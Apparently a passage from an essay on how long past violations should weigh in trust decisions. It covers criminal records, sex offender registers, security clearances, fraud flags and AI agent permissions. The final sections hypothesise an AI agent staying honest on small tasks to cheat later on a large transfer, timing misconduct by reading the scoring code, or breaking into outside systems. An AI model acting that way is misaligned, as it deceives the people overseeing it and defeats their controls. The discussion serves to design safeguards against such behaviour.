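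Operators can also escape their records by founding a new company. Friedman and Resnick propose a remedy for individuals that might also work for companies. A trusted intermediary checks each person's identity and issues them one permanent pseudonym per market, using encryption so that even the intermediary doesn't know which pseudonym belongs to whom. For companies, the intermediary would have to check the owners, because one person can register many firms. Anyone without such a pseudonym could still take part, but would face a newcomer's restrictions or have to post a deposit.

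Model records depend on the developer's honesty. Most companies use a model through its developer's service and can't compute its fingerprint, so they learn of a change only if the developer announces it. Developers also have a reason to call an upgrade minor when the old record is good and major when it is bad. A fixed rule for how much of the record a new version inherits, regardless of the label, would remove that incentive. Developers with good records would then have to rebuild most of their reputation after each update, but for a program that can mean a few days of tests rather than years of waiting.

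## Threats that should not be forgotten

Any rule that lets a record lapse will sometimes give a dangerous person or program another chance. In August 2002 Ian Huntley, a school caretaker, murdered two ten-year-old girls, Holly Wells and Jessica Chapman, in the English town of Soham. Between 1995 and 1999, police in Humberside, where he then lived, had dealt with eight allegations that he had committed sexual offenses. None led to a conviction, and the school that hired him in 2001 did not know about them. A British government inquiry led by Michael Bichard reported on the case in 2004.

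While investigating a rape allegation, PC Harding noticed four separate rape inquiries involving Huntley. According to The Independent, Harding wrote an intelligence report that called Huntley a "serial sex attacker" and said he seemed to choose women who would not make ideal witnesses. It was the only intelligence report anyone wrote about Huntley. Civilian staff apparently deleted it in July 2000 while "weeding" the files.

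Deletion was only one of the failures. Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes Bichard's finding that Humberside's system for creating records never once worked in the force's contacts with Huntley. Most of the allegations never became intelligence reports, so there was little to delete. Bichard blamed the guidance and training of the staff who entered and deleted information, not the Data Protection Act. The vetting failed too, because police in Cambridgeshire searched national records under Nixon, a surname Huntley was using, but not under Huntley.

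A seven-year look-back period would not have hidden any of the eight allegations either, because the oldest was about six years old when the school hired him.

The case is a better argument for keeping weak allegations together. Suppose that one man in 1,000 is a serial attacker, and that such a man is ten times as likely as any other to face an allegation from a given woman. One allegation raises the chance that he is an attacker from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If the women don't know each other, a second raises it to 9 percent, a third to 50 percent and a fourth to 91 percent. A clerk who deletes each allegation because a 1 percent chance seems too low to keep on file will still estimate 1 percent after the fourth.

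### When a precaution is worth its cost

A murder is so terrible that almost any check seems worthwhile. For ordinary decisions, a simple rule is to act on a record as long as

*p* × *H* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability of harm, *H* is what the harm would cost, and *c* is the cost of the precaution, including its cost to the person checked.

In the invented group of 1,000 people whose individual risks never change, the yearly risk among those who stay clean falls from 10.4 percent to 2.4 percent over ten years. Suppose an employer can prevent a $1,500 loss with a yearly review that costs $50. The review pays for itself while the risk is above 50/1,500, or 3.3 percent. The risk is 3.5 percent after six clean years and 3.1 percent after seven, so the employer should stop the reviews after seven.

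| Loss the review prevents | Risk above which it pays | Review people with a violation? | Review people with no record (2 percent risk)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 16.7% | No | No |
| $700 | 7.1% | Until 2 clean years | No |
| $1,500 | 3.3% | Until 7 clean years | No |
| $2,000 | 2.5% | Until 10 clean years | No |
| $5,000 | 1.0% | Always | Always |

When the potential loss is $5,000, reviewing people with a violation stays worthwhile however old the violation is, but the employer should review everyone else too. If a review costs $50, the record affects the decision only for losses between about $480 and $2,500.

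These figures assume that the review always works. If it prevents only half of the $1,500 losses, the risk has to be above 6.7 percent to justify a review, and the employer should stop reviewing after three clean years.

Severe harm therefore doesn't always call for a long memory, because the rule depends on the ratio of the precaution's cost to the loss. A $2,000 precaution against a $50,000 loss is worth taking only if the chance of that loss is above 4 percent, and this group's risk falls below that after six clean years. Easy precautions against grave harm, such as not leaving any adult alone with a child, should apply to everyone. The record is most useful for deciding who should face burdensome ones, such as being refused a job. The English filtering rules fit this reasoning because they let a care home see convictions that a warehouse can't.

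### Sexual offenses and lifetime registers

Many people who accept time limits would make an exception for sexual offenses. Every American state has a public register of people convicted of them, and in Michigan 70 percent of registrants living in the community must stay on it for life.

Hanson, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *High-Risk Sex Offenders May Not Be High Risk Forever*, pooled 21 samples with 7,740 people and studied their reoffending over 20 years. Of the people rated high-risk at release, 22 percent reoffended sexually within five years. Of those who went ten years without a new sexual offense, 4.2 percent reoffended in the next five. On average, sexual offenders' risk halves with every five offense-free years, so the high-risk group's risk fell slightly faster than average.

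Hanson, Marquez Alcala and Prescott (2025), in *How Public Registries Obscure Sexual Recidivism Risk*, counted convictions for new sexual offenses among all 45,145 people on Michigan's register, excluding time in prison. About 5 percent of people released in the late 1990s had such a conviction within five years. The risk was roughly 2 percent over each of the next two five-year periods and about 1 percent after that, so it did not halve steadily.

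The three researchers estimate that about half of the 35,106 registered people in the community are no more likely to commit a sexual offense than men in general, about 2 percent of whom do so in their lifetime. They did not have a risk score for everyone, so they assumed that the registered people started with the same mix of risks as similar groups elsewhere. They also lacked reliable data on nonsexual convictions, so their estimate ranges from 16,574 people if everyone had a new nonsexual conviction to 19,994 if nobody did.

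A permanent flag therefore outlasts the risk in most cases, but the right length depends heavily on where a person starts. If risk halves every five years, someone with a 5 percent risk over the first five years needs about 7 clean years to reach 2 percent, while someone with a 22 percent risk needs about 17. (Two percent is roughly the five-year rate of first sexual offenses among people released after other crimes.)

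Michigan bases the length of sex offender registration on the offense and earlier convictions, without assessing the person. Among people with a score on Static-99R, the most widely used risk tool for sexual offending, 63 percent of those in the lowest tier were above average risk, compared with 28 percent of those in the lifetime tier. These figures may exaggerate the mismatch between tier and risk, since only people who had been in prison had scores, and someone imprisoned for one of the milder offenses probably had a worse history than others in that tier.

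Public opinion can push the acceptable level of risk so low that no record could meet it. In one study of jurors, 54 percent thought a 1 percent chance of a new sexual offense, half the lifetime risk for men in general, was enough to confine someone for life after the sentence ended.

These figures are harder to trust because the researchers could count only convictions, not undetected offenses. Hanson and colleagues answer that if two groups have the same recorded rate, and the authorities detect the same share of offenses in both, their true rates are also the same. They cite some evidence that the authorities detect a larger share of the offenses committed by people with a past conviction, which would make the comparison overstate those people's risk relative to others.

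A long clean period may select for people who are good at not getting caught. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 men keep offending, and that each year police catch 20 percent of the careless half and 2 percent of the careful half. After ten years, 5 careless and 41 careful offenders still have clean records. Among all the men with clean records, the share caught each year has fallen from 1.1 percent to 0.2 percent, but the share still offending has only halved, from 10 percent to 5.

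Keeping people on the sex offender register for longer wouldn't catch those who are careful to avoid detection, and people with a past conviction commit fewer than a tenth of sexual crimes. Both are reasons for precautions that cover everyone. Hanson and colleagues did the original analysis as expert witnesses for people challenging the register in court, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their work.

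### How security clearances treat old misconduct

The US government lets time reduce the weight of many kinds of misconduct when it decides who may see secrets, even though one spy can do enormous damage. Under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, in force since June 2017, a crime, a mishandled document or a break-in to a computer system can stop counting if "so much time has elapsed" that it is unlikely to happen again and doesn't cast doubt on the person's reliability now. The same applies even to past association with groups that advocate violence against the government.

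The security clearance guidelines set no number of years. According to ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, there is no general rule for how long someone must wait after a crime. The adjudicator, who decides the case, also considers how serious and frequent the conduct was, the person's age at the time, and any signs of rehabilitation. In one case, the Department of Defense (2017) found that a drunk-driving offense from 2005 was no longer recent enough to be a concern, but the applicant still didn't get access, apparently because of other criminal conduct.

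In security clearance decisions, any remaining doubt counts against the applicant, a much stricter standard than most employers use. When the risk is uncertain, an adjudicator can sensibly grant access on conditions, such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements. The system relies on trained people who investigate each case, so a company that makes thousands of automatic decisions a day can't simply copy it. But if time can reduce the weight of a crime for someone who handles state secrets, it is hard to see why it should never do so for a warehouse worker.

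### Waiting for a record to expire

A patient wrongdoer can wait out a published time limit. Suppose a bookkeeper who once diverted a payment loses access to the company's bank account for two years. If she wants to steal a much larger sum, she can work honestly until her access returns. The company can't infer from those two years that she won't steal, because she would have worked honestly whether or not she planned to.

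Waiting periods can even raise the share of patient wrongdoers in a group. If ten of them join the invented group of 1,000, they make up 1 percent of it at the start. After ten clean years, most of the impulsive offenders have dropped out, and the patient ones make up 1.7 percent of those who remain.

Few people plan to steal from a shop seven years in advance, so this is a minor worry with the warehouse applicant. It is more serious with spies and professional fraudsters, and with AI agents, which lose almost nothing by waiting.

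A severity floor stops the weight of the gravest violations from falling below a set level:

weight = max(*F*, *W* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)),

where *F* is the floor. With a starting weight of 100, a half-life of two years and a floor of 30, the weight falls for about three and a half years and then stays at 30. Congress set a floor of this kind for clearances in the Bond Amendment of 2008. Someone who has served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year can't enter the most sensitive programs, however long ago it was, unless the agency grants a waiver. The adjudicator first applies the ordinary rules, including those on time, and must justify any waiver in writing. Agencies report their waivers to Congress each year.

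Severity is a poor guide to risk, as Michigan's tiers suggest, so a floor based on severity can wrong some people. This floor wrongs fewer people because it triggers a review rather than a refusal.

A system can also forget each repeat violation more slowly. If the half-life is one year for a first violation and doubles each time, then after four years a first violation keeps 6 percent of its weight, a second 25 percent and a third 50 percent. This fits the slow fall in risk among Dutch people with long criminal histories. ClearanceJobs' *Time Alone does not Mitigate a Long History of Criminal Conduct* describes a judge who granted a security clearance to a man with such a history. The Department of Defense appealed, and the site's writer thinks the judge misapplied the rule on time. But slower forgetting magnifies the effects of uneven policing.

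Random review prevents people from waiting for a date after which they know their transfers won't be checked. If a company checks 5 percent of all transfers, whatever the sender's record, it has about a 40 percent chance of catching someone who steals ten times but only a 5 percent chance of catching someone who steals once. Random checks therefore offer little protection against a single disastrous theft, and they take up honest people's time. It is fairer to publish the rate of checks and hide only which transfers will be checked. If the company hid the rule itself, for instance by keeping the length of its look-back period secret, nobody could work out when a violation stops counting or challenge a mistake.

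American security clearances have moved in this direction. ExecutiveGov reports that in 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency ended periodic reinvestigations of contractors and now relies on continuous vetting. Contractors still have to update a questionnaire every five years, but their records may now be checked between updates.

The last remedy is to restore trust only when there is new evidence, instead of on a set date. *Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time* notes that scores based on fixed facts, such as criminal history, are poor at detecting change. Tools that assess things a person can change do better, but need more time and expertise. Reassessment also requires a chance to show good behavior, which the shunned agents in Cairn's simulation lacked. A patient wrongdoer might still pass the assessment, so it is safer to restore permissions in steps, each small enough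 that the company could tolerate a mistake.

### Too many old flags

When real threats are rare, most flags are mistakes. If flags never expire, the mistaken flags accumulate faster than the correct ones.

Suppose a payment company has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are fraudsters. Each year its software flags half of the fraudsters and 1 percent of the honest customers. The company's staff can investigate 1,000 flagged customers a year, chosen at random.

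| How long a flag counts | Fraudsters with a flag | Honest customers with a flag | Fraudsters found in 1,000 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | 999 | 48 |
| 2 years | 75 | 1,988 | 36 |
| 10 years | 100 | 9,552 | 10 |

With a ten-year memory, the company flags every fraudster but finds only ten of them, and it puts nearly one in ten honest customers under suspicion. Similarly, a parent who looks up the neighborhood on Michigan's register sees many people who pose almost no extra risk and can't tell which few are dangerous.

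The old flags are still useful if the company counts them. Over ten years, the software would flag about 95 of the fraudsters but only about 11 honest customers at least three times. Investigating those roughly 106 people would find almost every fraudster. Ten years of data are therefore useful for finding patterns, but not for judging someone on a single flag.

Counting repeated flags works only if false flags occur independently. If the software keeps flagging an honest woman because she shares a name with a criminal, she will have three flags within a few years. Investigators therefore need to check whether the flags have a common cause before treating them as a pattern.

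### A lasting log and a fading weight

A system can avoid both problems by keeping old violations in a log and giving them a separate weight in daily decisions. The weight falls with time or new evidence, and routine decisions, such as those about a warehouse job or a small loan, use only this weight. The log keeps the details for much longer, but investigators may open it only in defined cases, such as after a new violation, during a search for repeated allegations, or when someone asks for much more responsibility.

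Under this arrangement, Harding's report would have carried little or no weight if Huntley had applied for a warehouse job, but an officer vetting him for a school would have read it. English police can still disclose unproven allegations they consider relevant on the fullest certificates for work with children.

A log creates its own risks. Criminals may steal it, and employers will want access once they know it exists. Staff should have to give a reason each time they open it, and a second log should record who opened it. Entries should record whether anyone proved the allegation, since a reader ten years later won't know. The log also needs an end date, though a distant one.

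Keeping a lasting log of AI agents' behavior costs little and raises fewer privacy questions than keeping one on people, although it may contain customers' data. The log also reveals patterns that don't show up in the scores. If fifty copies of the payments agent each ask for a forbidden file in a different month, each copy's score has time to recover and none falls far. But an investigator who searches the log finds fifty similar requests, which point to a fault in the model or its instructions.

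It is harder to decide when to restore an agent's authority if a single failure could be severe. Suppose that having a person approve a transfer costs $20 and catches every bad transfer, and that the company loses the whole sum if a bad one goes through. By the cost rule, approval is worthwhile for a $500 transfer while the chance that it is bad is above 4 percent, and for a $1 million transfer while the chance is above 1 in 50,000. By the rule of thumb for clean trials, the company needs about 75 clean transfers to be confident that the rate is below 4 percent, and about 150,000 to be confident that it is below 1 in 50,000.

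In the AGENTCAP scheme, 79 normal actions restore the payments agent's score to the level at which it can send money. Even if all 79 were transfers, they would justify dropping human approval only for sums up to about $530. The same short history without a violation would justify no more than that, so every agent should need approval for a million-dollar transfer. For sums in between, the violation is a reason to require more evidence from this agent than from others.

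An agent, or the person controlling it, could handle thousands of small invoices honestly while waiting to cheat on a large one. If the scoring software is open source, the agent's owner can also read the half-life in the code and work out when a violation will stop mattering. For large sums, the company should therefore require approval or set a hard limit instead of relying on the score.

Severity floors make sense for agents too. If a model has broken into outside systems, the company could require human approval for any network access until the developer shows a new version doesn't do the same. A floor for an agent can end sooner than one for a person, because testers can repeat the original situation. They should hide some of the tests among the agent's ordinary tasks, so the model is less likely to recognize them.
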